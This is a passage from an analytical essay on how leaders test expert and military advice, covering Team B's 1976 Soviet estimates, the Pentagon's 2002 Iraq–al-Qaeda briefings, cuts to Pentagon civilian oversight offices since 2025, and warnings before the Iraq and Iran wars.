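Two American cases show the problem. Both challenged intelligence analysts more than military officers, but analysts have much the same advantage over politicians as officers do, since they know more and largely control what politicians read. In 1976 a group of outside experts called Team B, which included several generals, judged Soviet nuclear forces to be more threatening than the CIA did. In 2002 Pentagon staff claimed closer ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda than the intelligence agencies did.

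### The board that doubted the estimates

National Intelligence Estimates are the joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies. In the 1970s the director of central intelligence, who also ran the CIA, issued one each year on the Soviet nuclear forces that could reach the United States. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, thought these estimates understated Soviet progress. Its chairman was Admiral George Anderson, who had clashed with McNamara over the blockade of Cuba. In August 1975 he proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Gerald Ford, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978).

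The director, William Colby, with the unanimous backing of the agencies' chiefs, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already in progress. Three board members, including the physicist Edward Teller, examined it and found weaknesses. The board asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

Team B consisted of three panels. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another studied Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. Board members helped choose the experts, who could examine the secret data that the government's own analysts used.

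Pipes's panel had to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates described and, if so, explain why the estimates were unsatisfactory. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more somber view of the Soviet threat. They had at most twelve weeks, which they considered too little. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes opened the meeting by handing out a letter from a board member that set out the purpose of the experiment.

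Nobody asked another panel whether there was a good case that the threat was smaller. Friedman's survey suggests that asking only one version of the question was risky even with impartial experts.

### From weapons to intentions

American satellites could show how many missile silos the Soviet Union had, but not why it had built them. Pipes's panel argued that the estimates relied too heavily on such "hard" data and judged Soviet intentions by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a mistake it called mirror-imaging. Most American strategists regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimates tended to treat Soviet weapons as a deterrent. The panel gave more weight to Soviet doctrine and past behavior, and concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war and that they ultimately sought to dominate the world.

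This changed how the panel read individual weapons programs. An analyst who thinks Moscow wants to deter an attack can see bomb shelters and hardened command posts as protection in case deterrence fails. Pipes's panel looked at the shelters and command posts together with mobile missiles, anti-satellite tests and other programs, and saw preparations to win a war. It complained that the estimates judged each program separately and so missed the programs' combined effect.

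Mirror-imaging is a real danger, and the panel was sensible to look at the programs together. But it replaced one assumption about Soviet thinking with another that was just as hard to check. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended the panel's work, pointed out that Soviet military writers believed nuclear wars had winners and losers. Officers in most countries write about how to win wars, though, so their manuals are weak evidence of what political leaders would risk. The panel also chose not to assess how likely the Soviet Union was to achieve its aims, which a president would need to know when deciding what to spend on defense.

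Pipes's panel complained, among other things, that the estimates treated Soviet programs as essentially a reaction to American ones. *Watching the Bear*, a later CIA collection of essays on the agency's Soviet analysis, finds instead that estimators hardly ever considered that Soviet aims and programs might depend partly on what the United States did. If so, the panel was criticizing the estimators for an assumption they rarely made.

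### The argument over fairness

The panels and the government's analysts wrote their drafts separately and then met formally three times. The Senate committee thought the technical discussions went well, with concessions on both sides. The meeting on Soviet objectives was less productive, partly because the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to argue with prestigious and articulate opponents. Someone then leaked details to the press, which reported, falsely according to the committee, that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate.

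The committee approved of outside review in principle but concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the result on Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for political pressure on the estimate. He noted that agencies could already record dissents and the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA or the State Department.

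Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the board wanted to know why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to hire people who disagreed with those estimates. He imagined a similar panel in 1962 of experts who had doubted the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

Moynihan's argument justifies hiring critics to look for mistakes. It is a weaker reason for giving a president the critics' estimate as an alternative to the official one, unless a second panel has looked for mistakes in the opposite direction. Krishna and Morgan's case for hearing opposed experts would apply if the agencies had all leaned the opposite way from Team B. But the committee found that the agencies' analysts held a wide range of views and that the exercise had wrongly cast them as doves, so Team B supported one side of an argument the agencies were already having.

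### How the forecasts turned out

Wallop's better objection to the report was that the committee had judged the procedure without asking who was right. Some of the answers are now available.

Pipes's panel expected the Soviet Union to have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The Soviets had about 235, according to Anne Cahn's history of the episode, *Killing Détente* (1998). The forecast was more than twice the true figure, but it was specific enough for anyone to check.

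The panel's argument about submarines was harder to check. The Soviet navy could not find American missile submarines, and Soviet scientists were working on ways to detect them by means other than sound. American intelligence had not seen a working system, but the panel suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Some Soviet submarines did carry sensors that could pick up a vessel's wake, but no evidence has emerged that they could reliably find American missile submarines. The panel's reasoning was also faulty, because the lack of sightings could not make a hidden system more likely. American intelligence would have seen nothing if no system existed, and might have seen nothing if the Soviets had hidden one well.

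The panel on missile accuracy argued that Soviet missiles might be more accurate than American intelligence had estimated. American estimates of their accuracy rose in the late 1970s, which added to fears that a surprise attack could destroy American missiles in their silos. In 1985 the CIA concluded that the SS-19, one of the main missiles involved, was considerably less accurate than it had thought. The technical panels had been the best-run part of the exercise, so even a fair exchange between experts can produce a wrong answer.

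The panel's record on Soviet intentions is mixed. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, which fits the panel's prediction that Moscow would take more risks. After the Cold War, researchers working for the Pentagon interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons designers. As the panel had said, these men had planned seriously for fighting a nuclear war and had not adopted the American theory of deterrence. But the researchers concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. The panel had also played down economic limits on Soviet forces, but the CIA concluded in 1983 that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976.

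The CIA's own record was poor too. Wallop described how analysts had wrongly predicted, first that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that they would not greatly exceed it. The board therefore had good reason to worry in 1975. But in April 1989 the CIA evaluated its forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces and found that those made from 1974 to 1986 had overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernize. The estimates were already too high when Team B met, and Pipes's panel wanted to raise them further.

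A method can be worth keeping even if the people who proposed it made bad forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the Team B report and argues that some of the habits the report criticized still distort American assessments. It is reasonable to check any estimate for mirror-imaging, including one that overstates the threat.

### Two Pentagon offices and one briefing

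Paul Wolfowitz, one of Team B's advisers, was deputy secretary of defense when al-Qaeda attacked the United States on September 11, 2001. Douglas Feith was the Pentagon's senior policy official, and his staff included two small groups that journalists and politicians often confused. *Special Plans and Double Meanings* (Richelson, 2014) uses declassified documents to tell them apart.

The Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group reviewed existing intelligence on terrorist networks and the governments that supported them. It began in October 2001 as a team of two, who produced a briefing of more than 150 slides on how terrorist groups cooperated. Both had left by the end of January 2002, and two intelligence officers replaced them. One officer left in April, and the group ended when the other left in January 2003.

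The Office of Special Plans was a policy office for Iraq and its neighbors. Feith created it in late summer 2002 by enlarging the Pentagon's existing office for the northern Persian Gulf. Its staff wrote papers on matters such as a provisional government for Iraq. Feith says he chose a vague name because an openly labeled Iraq office would have suggested that the president had already decided on war, but the name encouraged people to imagine secret plots. The Department of Defense described the office in a letter as a consumer of intelligence, not a producer. The office returned to its old name in July 2003.

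Neither office ran the disputed work on Iraq and al-Qaeda, although the Evaluation Group's last member took part in it. In January 2002 Wolfowitz complained to Feith that they were making little progress in collecting intelligence on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. That July he told his special assistant and two members of Feith's staff to critically review what the agencies had reported. One of them, an analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), wrote a paper, "Iraq and al-Qaida: Making the Case".

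She had some reason to distrust the agencies. Earlier that year she found a 1998 CIA report that Osama bin Laden had requested and received training from an Iraqi service, and she urged the DIA to circulate it. A senior analyst told her the information was old and that publishing it would be "playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz". This account comes from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy's *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), which defends the work. If it is accurate, at least one intelligence official also let politics affect what he passed on.

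The three staff members turned the paper into a briefing. They assumed that secular Iraqi officials and religious extremists might cooperate against a common enemy, and accused the agencies of ruling this out. They also argued that both sides would want to hide their relationship, and one of their findings was that Iraq and al-Qaeda were very good at doing so. Like Team B's argument about submarines, this made the shortage of evidence look less damaging to their case than it was.

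They gave the briefing three times in 2002, and changed it for each audience.

| Audience | Date | Iraqi coordination with al-Qaeda, including on September 11 | Slide criticizing the intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld | August 8 | "One indication" | Included |
| CIA director George Tenet | August 15 | "One possible indication" | Left out |
| Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff | September | "Some indications" | Included |

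Feith said his staff left the critical slide out of Tenet's briefing because of its tone, but Tenet was the person best placed to answer it. The White House version also included a slide on a supposed meeting in Prague between Mohamed Atta, the leader of the September 11 hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The staff called this a "known contact". The report came from the Czech intelligence service, and the consensus among American agencies was that nobody could verify it.

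The agencies had a chance to respond before the White House briefing. On August 14 a DIA analyst went through the 26 points in the original paper and disagreed with more than half. Tenet called the briefing he received from the Pentagon staff "useful", though he later said he was politely ending the meeting, and he arranged for his analysts to meet the staff on August 20. The CIA then made minor changes to its own report. It also offered to record the Pentagon staff's objections in footnotes, but the staff declined because they were not intelligence officers. In September the staff briefed Hadley and Libby at the White House without explaining which of their claims the agencies disputed.

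### The inspector general and Feith's defense

In February 2007, Thomas Gimble, the Defense Department's acting inspector general, reported that Feith's office had broken no law and that its superiors had authorized the work. But he called the work "inappropriate" because the staff had not clearly shown where they differed from the intelligence agencies, and had in some cases presented their conclusions as intelligence. He found nothing wrong with the Evaluation Group's earlier briefing on terrorist networks, and concluded that the Office of Special Plans had played no part in the disputed work. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008) records that he repeatedly told senators he took no position on whether Feith's office or the agencies were right.

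In an interview for The New York Sun's *Pre-War Intel Inappropriate but not Illegal*, Feith called it "bizarre" to find that the work was inappropriate but authorized. His former office argued in its comments on Gimble's draft that Wolfowitz and Rumsfeld were entitled to ask their own staff for a critique and to share it with whomever they liked. The officials who heard the briefing already had the CIA's reports and could see that the Pentagon staff disagreed with those reports. The office also warned that forcing policy staff to state the agencies' consensus every time they departed from it would discourage hard questions.

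The first argument is sound, but it shows only that Wolfowitz had the right to ask, which Gimble accepted. The second is weaker, because Hadley probably knew that the CIA was more skeptical but could not have known from the slides that it doubted the Prague meeting in particular. As for discouraging questions, one more slide listing the disputed points would have been enough, and the staff had already gone over those points with the agencies in August.

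Feith's office had a stronger case that Iraq and al-Qaeda had been in contact. Tenet told Congress that there was solid reporting of senior-level contacts over a decade, and he mentioned reports that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use poisons and gases. But the Pentagon briefing described a "mature symbiotic relationship", and Gimble found that the available intelligence did not fully support this.

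The Senate's intelligence committee also investigated, and in July 2004 it reported unanimously that policymakers' probing questions had improved the CIA's work on terrorism. Some analysts had rechecked their files and found information they had missed. It also found that officials had not pressured analysts to change their conclusions. By June 2008 its new chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, disagreed. Rockefeller (2008), in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, said that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, and called the officials' claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda unsubstantiated. By then the committee had left the disputed briefing to Gimble, and its final report on Feith's office dealt with secret meetings between Pentagon officials and Iranians. According to Inter Press Service, ten members, including two Republicans, supported the 2008 reports,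 and five Republicans dissented.

The clearest evidence of who was right came after the invasion, when Americans could question Iraqi officials and read their files. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) concluded that Saddam Hussein had distrusted al-Qaeda and refused its requests for help. Investigators could confirm only one of the meetings reported before the war, and the one in Prague had probably never happened. The agencies had therefore judged the relationship more accurately than the Pentagon staff. But they were wrong about the training in poisons and gases, having relied largely on a prisoner who later withdrew his story. They were also badly wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, so Wolfowitz was right not to accept all their conclusions without question.

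### Conditions for a useful second opinion

As Moynihan pointed out, any panel will look biased to the people it criticizes, so a leader cannot avoid the charge by looking for experts without views. The Senate committee recommended panels with a broad mix of opinion. Wallop feared that such panels would weaken their findings to reach agreement, and preferred separate teams that each made the best case they could. His approach is probably better for a leader who has time to hear both teams, because it shows how far the evidence can support each side. A leader who can commission only one panel needs a mixed one. The committee wrote that policymakers "must define the questions, not the answers", so whoever commissions the work should ask an open question in either case.

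It also helps if the person who wants a particular answer does not control every review. Bush had several groups studying the Iraq War separately in late 2006, which made it harder for any one of them to present its view as the only alternative.

A second team needs to present its evidence so that a busy official can judge it. Hadley did not need to understand intelligence work to see the difference between a "known contact" and an unverified report from a foreign service. For each important claim, the team could state where it came from, who disputes it, and what evidence would prove it wrong. It would be hard to say what evidence would disprove claims about hidden submarine detectors or secret alliances, so a leader should give them less weight.

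The first team should be able to answer the second in front of the person who will decide. In 2002 the CIA and DIA raised their objections with the officials who wrote the briefing, and those officials then presented it at the White House without the agencies there. It would have been simple to include both sides, although the agencies would have needed to send people senior enough to defend their objections. If secrecy or timing rules out a joint meeting, the second team can attach the first team's written reply to its report.

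Someone independent of both teams should also compare their forecasts with events. If an official had checked the number of Backfires every year from 1977, a president would have learned well before 1984 that production was falling behind the panel's forecast. But this comparison takes years, and leaders must make many decisions sooner. The United States invaded Iraq six months after the White House briefing, and the Senate committee published its postwar findings three and a half years after the invasion.

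## Civilian staff who can check the military's work

Lloyd George questioned the Admiralty about convoys for months without discovering that its answers relied on a bad count of ships, because none of his advisers knew which ships the figures included. An American defense secretary has several offices of civilians whose job is to know such details.

The under secretary of defense for policy advises the secretary on strategy and on dealings with other countries. The Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) examines what the armed services want to buy and what it will cost. A testing office oversees trials to find out whether new weapons work. From 1973, a small Office of Net Assessment studied how American forces compared with those of rivals over the long term.

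### How civilians review a budget or a war plan

*Civilian Workforce* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes how a defense budget passes through the first two offices. Suppose the secretary wants the services to prepare mainly for a war in the Pacific. The under secretary for policy writes that priority into guidance for the services, and CAPE tells them how much money to plan on. The Navy then sends the secretary's office a proposal for what it needs over the next five years. If the Navy has put most of the money into ships it already wanted and little into the missiles a Pacific war would require, CAPE's analysts can point out the mismatch and adjust the proposal. They combine all the services' proposals into one five-year plan, and the department then prepares its yearly request to Congress. The process takes about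 two and a half years.

The Navy knows its ships better than CAPE does, but CAPE sees every service's proposals and has no programs of its own to protect. The secretary can therefore use CAPE's analysts to check the Navy's figures, provided the analysts know enough to recognize a padded estimate.

War plans go through a similar review. The under secretary for policy helps the secretary set guidance for the regional commands' plans and review the finished plans. A civilian reviewer is unlikely to improve the timetable for moving a division, but may notice that it depends on an ally opening its ports.

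Eric Edelman, who ran the Pentagon's policy office in President George W. Bush's second term, told Harshaw in *What the Pentagon Needs From Civilians, and Vice Versa* that he and his counterpart on the Joint Staff, Lieutenant General John Sattler, gave Defense Secretary Robert Gates more useful advice because they combined political and battlefield experience. Edelman had just been ambassador to Turkey, and Sattler had commanded the forces that retook the Iraqi city of Fallujah in 2004. When they dealt with a reactor that North Korea was building in Syria, they questioned the intelligence agencies closely because they remembered the mistakes about Iraq's weapons. Edelman may have been generous in describing his own work, but the example shows what a civilian can add even when the officer knows far more about fighting.

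### The 2018 warning about muted civilians

Edelman later led the National Defense Strategy Commission with Gary Roughead, a retired head of the Navy. Congress had asked the Commission to assess the first Trump administration's defense strategy. In November 2018 the Commission reported that civilian voices had been "relatively muted" on central questions of defense policy, "undermining the concept of civilian control". In *Is civilian control of the military eroding?*, O'Hanlon (2018) writes that the Commission was mainly worried about decisions on when and where to send aircraft carriers and other major forces. The secretary of defense approves these moves, but the Joint Staff prepares the proposals and knows which units are ready. A carrier in the Persian Gulf cannot also be in the Pacific, so a series of routine deployments can amount to a choice about which region matters more.

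Vacancies were part of the problem. In March 2018, more than a year into the administration, Gventer and colleagues noted that about ten Pentagon jobs requiring Senate confirmation were still empty, including assistant secretary for strategy, plans and capabilities. The magazine Foreign Policy had reported in November 2017 that Defense Secretary James Mattis was relying more on senior officers than on the civilians temporarily filling such posts.

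Edelman traced the imbalance much further back, to the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. He said the reforms had created large and capable military staffs whose officers return to the Pentagon repeatedly, forming "a kind of permanent government". He gave no head counts for the two sides. His concern was the number and quality of people who advise senior officials, so the total number of civilians, which had been growing in some ways, would have been misleading. Officers have a predictable career path and time for graduate study, whereas civilians get few places at the war colleges. The policy office was also too short-staffed to release many of them for a year of study. When Edelman ran the office, he tried to create a proper career path for civilians, with little success.

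Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, agreed that Mattis had taken too long to assemble his civilian team but thought the Commission had greatly exaggerated the danger. Civilian and military leaders agreed that Russia and China were the main threats. President Trump himself had made the sharpest policy changes, on North Korea and the Iran nuclear agreement. On Afghanistan, Mattis worked with the field commander and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to persuade a reluctant president to send more troops. Most of the Pentagon civilians O'Hanlon knew who worked on Afghanistan broadly agreed with them.

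This is good evidence that officers were not defying civilians, but weaker evidence that civilians were checking the officers' work, because muted civilians would also appear to agree. On Afghanistan, two of the three men O'Hanlon named were serving generals and the third, Mattis, was a retired one. O'Hanlon thought there might be too much consensus on some subjects, such as enlarging NATO. The Commission's claim is also hard to test, because neither Edelman in his interview nor O'Hanlon in his article identifies a deployment that a stronger civilian staff would have changed.

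O'Hanlon suggested that the Commission should have looked at the services' budgets. The 2018 strategy made Russia and China the services' priority, yet he saw no major change in their plans, except that larger budgets let them buy a bit more of everything. If he was right, civilians had set a new priority without getting the services to fund it. But the strategy was only ten months old, and a budget takes much longer than that to prepare.

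### Retired generals in the secretary's job

Mattis had retired from the Marines too recently to become secretary of defense without an exception from Congress. The law originally made former officers wait ten years, and Congress later reduced this to seven. OSD Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026) records three exceptions. Congress passed the first in September 1950 for General George Marshall, who served for a year during the Korean War. It passed the second for Mattis in January 2017, and the third only four years later for Lloyd Austin, who had argued with Obama's White House over troop numbers in Iraq. Congress has since restored the ten-year wait for former generals and admirals.

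The case for appointing a retired general is that it narrows the expertise gap immediately, because he has written war plans and can recognize a weak one. In 2017 the case was also political, since many people hoped that seasoned generals would steady an inexperienced president. Trump had made another retired Marine general, John Kelly, his secretary of homeland security and then his White House chief of staff.

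Lindsay Cohn, one of the scholars in the 2018 roundtable, thought Americans should be troubled that they were relying on military men to save them from the president they had elected. The Associated Press had reported that Mattis and Kelly privately agreed that one of them should always stay in the country to monitor orders from the White House. If the report was accurate, two unelected officials were trying to restrain the president they were supposed to advise.

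People with similar careers can also overlook the same problems. Mattis, Kelly and Dunford were all Marines who had known one another for decades, and the retired general Paul Eaton called the Marines a "small family". Goldman's argument implies that their agreement is less useful to a president. A retired general may know how to question a plan's supply arrangements but not think to question an assumption that he and the plan's writers have shared since they were lieutenants.

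Edelman did not think appointing a retired officer was necessarily a bad idea, but he said Congress should not waive the rule lightly. The risk depends heavily on who else works for the secretary. A retired general with a full staff of experienced civilians would still hear questions from people with other kinds of knowledge. Mattis, a retired general, took over the Pentagon when too many of its senior civilian jobs were empty.

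### What the cuts since 2025 removed

In early 2025, while the second Trump administration was also dismissing senior officers, the Pentagon announced that it would cut its civilian workforce by 5 to 8 percent. Using GAO's figures, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the workforce actually fell by 10.7 percent, from 778,188 civilians in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) reports that about 110,000 people left and some 30,000 joined. GAO found a similar decline across 22 major federal agencies, which together lost more than 11 percent of their workforce over the same period.

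The law requires the department to analyze how reducing its planned civilian workforce would affect seven things, including readiness and workload. GAO found that officials had not done this consistently and had no plan to study the results of the cuts. At least three organizations, including the Joint Staff, did not give Congress a required explanation of their proposed cuts. Some officials told GAO that the reductions had improved how their organizations worked, while others said the remaining staff were overstretched. Without the analysis, it is difficult to know which experience was more common.

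These totals are of very little use for judging civilian oversight. In September 2025, seven in ten of the department's civilians worked for the Army, Navy or Air Force. Many civilian employees maintain weapons, treat patients or manage supplies, and never see a war plan. GAO's breakdown has no separate figure for the secretary's own staff, so it is unclear whether the cuts spared the people who review plans or hit them especially hard.

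The register of officials gives a partial view of the policy office. In June 2026 Elbridge Colby was under secretary, but stand-ins were doing the jobs of his deputy and of the assistant secretary for strategy, plans and forces. A post with nearly the same title had been empty in March 2018. CAPE did have a director in June 2026, while on the military side the post of director of the Joint Staff was vacant.

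Colby's policy office has also lost two agencies. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved its agencies for security cooperation with other countries and for technology security to the Pentagon's acquisition office, according to Inside Defense's *DOD memo on arms transfer and security cooperation enterprise* (2025). This might weaken the policy office or leave Colby more time for strategy.

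The evidence of a decline is much better for weapons testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, saying a review had found redundant work. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer.

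A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the changes had streamlined some procedures but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapons programs on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. When work stopped on a support contract, staff had trouble getting test data for about two months. An analyst who has never worked on submarines will find it harder to notice when the Navy leaves a difficult test out of a submarine's trials.

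GAO documented that the office had fewer people and a heavier workload. The staff warned that troops could receive weapons with unrecorded faults, but this was a prediction, and the staff had an interest in getting their colleagues back. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) released a letter to Hegseth that called the cuts a "costly and reckless" purge. The letter relies on GAO's findings, so it is not separate evidence of harm. It will take years of using the weapons to learn whether the smaller office missed serious faults. Outsiders will now find this harder to judge because the department has stopped publishing the office's findings, as Terrill (2026) reported in August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The Pentagon says that its cuts to the office will save money.

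Hegseth wants to strengthen at least one civilian office, that of the assistant secretary who oversees special operations forces. Myers (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth wants to elevate the civilian special-ops chief*, that the office could get 100 staff and a $45 million budget. The job would also rise to the level of the civilian secretaries who run the Army, Navy and Air Force, but only if Congress agrees.

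### The Office of Net Assessment

Andrew Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment from its founding in 1973 until January 2015. It had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to a defense of the office from CNAS (2025). During the Cold War its analysts compared American and Soviet forces to see where each side was stronger and how the balance was changing. A budget analyst might ask whether the Navy can afford another submarine, while Marshall's staff might ask whether submarines would still be hard to find in twenty years.

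Long-range work like this is hard to evaluate. Andrew Krepinevich, who wrote the CNAS article and had once worked for Marshall, thought the office's record justified keeping it. Senator Charles Grassley thought it wasted money, and in 2020 he proposed cutting its budget to $10 million a year. In complaints to the Pentagon, he cited a workshop on Americans as a "warlike people" and a study that tried to diagnose Russian President Vladimir Putin. Neither a few odd projects nor a former employee's praise shows how good the office's work was overall. Comparing its old forecasts with what happened would be a better test.

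On March 13, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts canceled, according to a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). A Pentagon spokesman suggested that the office would reopen with a new focus but did not explain how its mission would differ, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reported. That October, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored it in a downgraded form. Yet the August 2026 edition of the Pentagon's register (OSD Historical Office, 2026) still lists the office and its director's post as abolished.

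Both accounts could be right if a smaller office now exists without a director who advises the secretary personally. That access was important because the office had no power over budgets or war plans, so its influence often depended on the director's relationship with the secretary. Donald Rumsfeld, for example, relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s. A restored office without that access could still produce good assessments, but its staff would have to persuade another official to pass the assessments to the secretary.

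## When leaders hear the experts and overrule them: Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026

An adviser with direct access to a leader can give a clear warning and still be overruled. In February 2003 the head of the US Army told Congress that an occupation of Iraq might need several hundred thousand soldiers, and the Pentagon's civilian leaders rejected his estimate. In February 2026 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly warned President Trump that a war with Iran could be long and that munitions were in short supply. Trump publicly denied that the chairman opposed a war, and he started the war five days later. Civilian leaders have the right to overrule military advice, even mistakenly, but it matters whether they understood it.

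### Rumsfeld and the size of the invasion force

The Pentagon's last formally approved plan for invading Iraq, from the mid-1990s, called for half a million troops and more than six months of preparation. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld pressed General Tommy Franks, the head of US military operations in the Middle East, to do it faster and with fewer troops. Michael O'Hanlon wrote in a 2004 essay for the Hoover Institution that Rumsfeld was right to demand a new plan. Some civilians had hoped to invade with a few tens of thousands of troops, but military planners talked them out of it. The force that invaded in March 2003 reached Baghdad in three weeks.

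Up to this point, the planning resembled Cohen's unequal dialogue. Rumsfeld challenged an old figure, and the officers gave up part of it and defended the rest. But nobody gave the occupation, which planners called Phase IV, the same scrutiny. The Third Infantry Division, which helped capture Baghdad, later reported that its superiors had given it no plan for this phase. Its soldiers did not know who was supposed to police the streets or guard weapons depots, and looters stripped hospitals while American troops stood by.

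Franks's planners had spent many hours discussing Phase IV, but they assumed much of the Iraqi army would survive and help keep order. Douglas Feith's policy office at the Pentagon did much of the other planning. O'Hanlon describes that work as reportedly shallow and too reliant on hopes that the exiled politician Ahmed Chalabi, or some of Saddam Hussein's more moderate generals, would take charge.

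General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, had commanded peacekeeping troops in Bosnia. On February 25, 2003, a senator asked him how many troops occupying Iraq would take. He answered "several hundred thousand", citing the country's size and ethnic tensions. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told another committee that such estimates were "wildly off the mark". He said he found it hard to imagine that keeping order would take more troops than defeating Saddam's army.

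An invading army needs enough troops to beat the enemy's army and can bypass most towns, while an occupying army needs troops wherever people live. Wolfowitz's argument sounds like common sense, but it didn't account for this difference. Shinseki had given a rough figure without showing how he reached it, so Wolfowitz had good reason to ask for his calculations, but he publicly dismissed the figure instead. Shinseki finished his four-year term that June, although people often say he was fired. But other officers had seen how the Pentagon treated him after he gave Congress an unwelcome number.

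The United States had roughly 150,000 troops in Iraq that summer. By American estimates, the insurgency grew from about 5,000 fighters in late 2003 to nearly 20,000 by mid-2004. Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation, later said the most important change would have been having more troops from the start. O'Hanlon agrees that more troops and a proper plan would probably have weakened the insurgency, though he admits this is not certain. Some of the worst mistakes, such as dissolving the Iraqi army, were not part of the war plan.

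### Too much questioning or too little

Michael Desch, writing in Foreign Affairs in 2007, blamed the kind of civilian meddling Cohen had praised. He wanted to go back to Huntington's division of labor.

Under this remedy, Rumsfeld would have left operations to Franks, but Franks wrote the plan, and the Joint Chiefs, apparently except for Shinseki, endorsed it. The occupation might still have depended on the assumption that the Iraqi army would survive. Desch could reply that Franks was working for a secretary who plainly wanted a small force, so the plan does not show what Franks would have done if left alone. Central Command's earlier plans support this reply because they had paid more attention to the aftermath.

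O'Hanlon's account fits the evidence better, however. He puts most of the blame on the administration, but he does not object to Rumsfeld's questions about the invasion. Rumsfeld went wrong by not asking equally hard questions about the aftermath. He could have done so without secret information, because the Army War College had published a study that February stressing the importance of security once Saddam fell.

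O'Hanlon also thinks officers should have done more than give way. Central Command could have planned for the occupation informally and called the work backup analysis. Rumsfeld would then have had that analysis to read when his assumptions failed, without any challenge to his authority. O'Hanlon even says that leaks to the press would have been justified and that some officers should probably have resigned. Feaver's argument counts against the leaks, since they would have let officers campaign against a lawful policy. Leaks might also have led Rumsfeld to consult fewer officers.

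### Caine's warnings about Iran

A crisis with Iran began in early January 2026. On February 23, Axios' *Trump's top general warns of Iran strike risks* cited two unnamed sources who said General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had warned Trump about becoming entangled in a long conflict. *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks* (Kemp and Dunlop, 2026) summarized similar newspaper reports. The Washington Post reported that Caine was worried about munitions shortages and a lack of allied support. The Wall Street Journal reported that he and other officials had warned of casualties and depleted air defenses.

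Trump answered the same day that it was "100 percent incorrect" that Caine opposed a war, and said Caine believed it would be "something easily won". Both accounts could be true, because a general can expect to win every battle and still expect a long war, and Trump did not say what he meant by winning. The Joint Chiefs' phrase "fair chance of ultimate success" had caused the same kind of confusion in 1961.

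Caine reportedly described the risks without recommending for or against an attack. His spokesman said on the record only that the chairman gives civilian leaders a range of options, with their risks, in confidence. This leaves the decision to the president and avoids the problem Obama complained about in 2009, when everyone knew what his commander wanted. But a president can more easily present a list of risks as support than a clear "I advise against this". Trump could still have learned something from Caine's manner, because Axios's sources said Caine had been "all-in" on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and was more cautious about Iran.

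Caine was also the only military leader who briefed Trump on Iran in the weeks before the war. A senior official confirmed to Axios that Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran Central Command and would direct the fighting, had not spoken to the president since the crisis began. Cooper might have agreed with Caine, but Trump could not compare their advice.

In early February, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued to Trump that an attack could quickly shatter Iran's forces and might bring down its government. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* uses news reports to describe how Trump's advisers responded. CIA director John Ratcliffe reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical". The essay calls the result "permission capture", in which a president hears accurate warnings but prefers the people who make action sound manageable. The term describes what happened better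 than it explains it, since it would fit almost any leader who rejected advice and then did badly. Evidence that Trump never asked why Ratcliffe and Netanyahu disagreed would make the explanation much stronger.

### What happened in the war

The United States and Israel attacked on February 28 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with many senior officials and commanders. Trump had said the war would take a few weeks. The two governments signed a memorandum in June that was supposed to end it, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on November 23 that talks had stalled. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. Iran was holding to its demands in early December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

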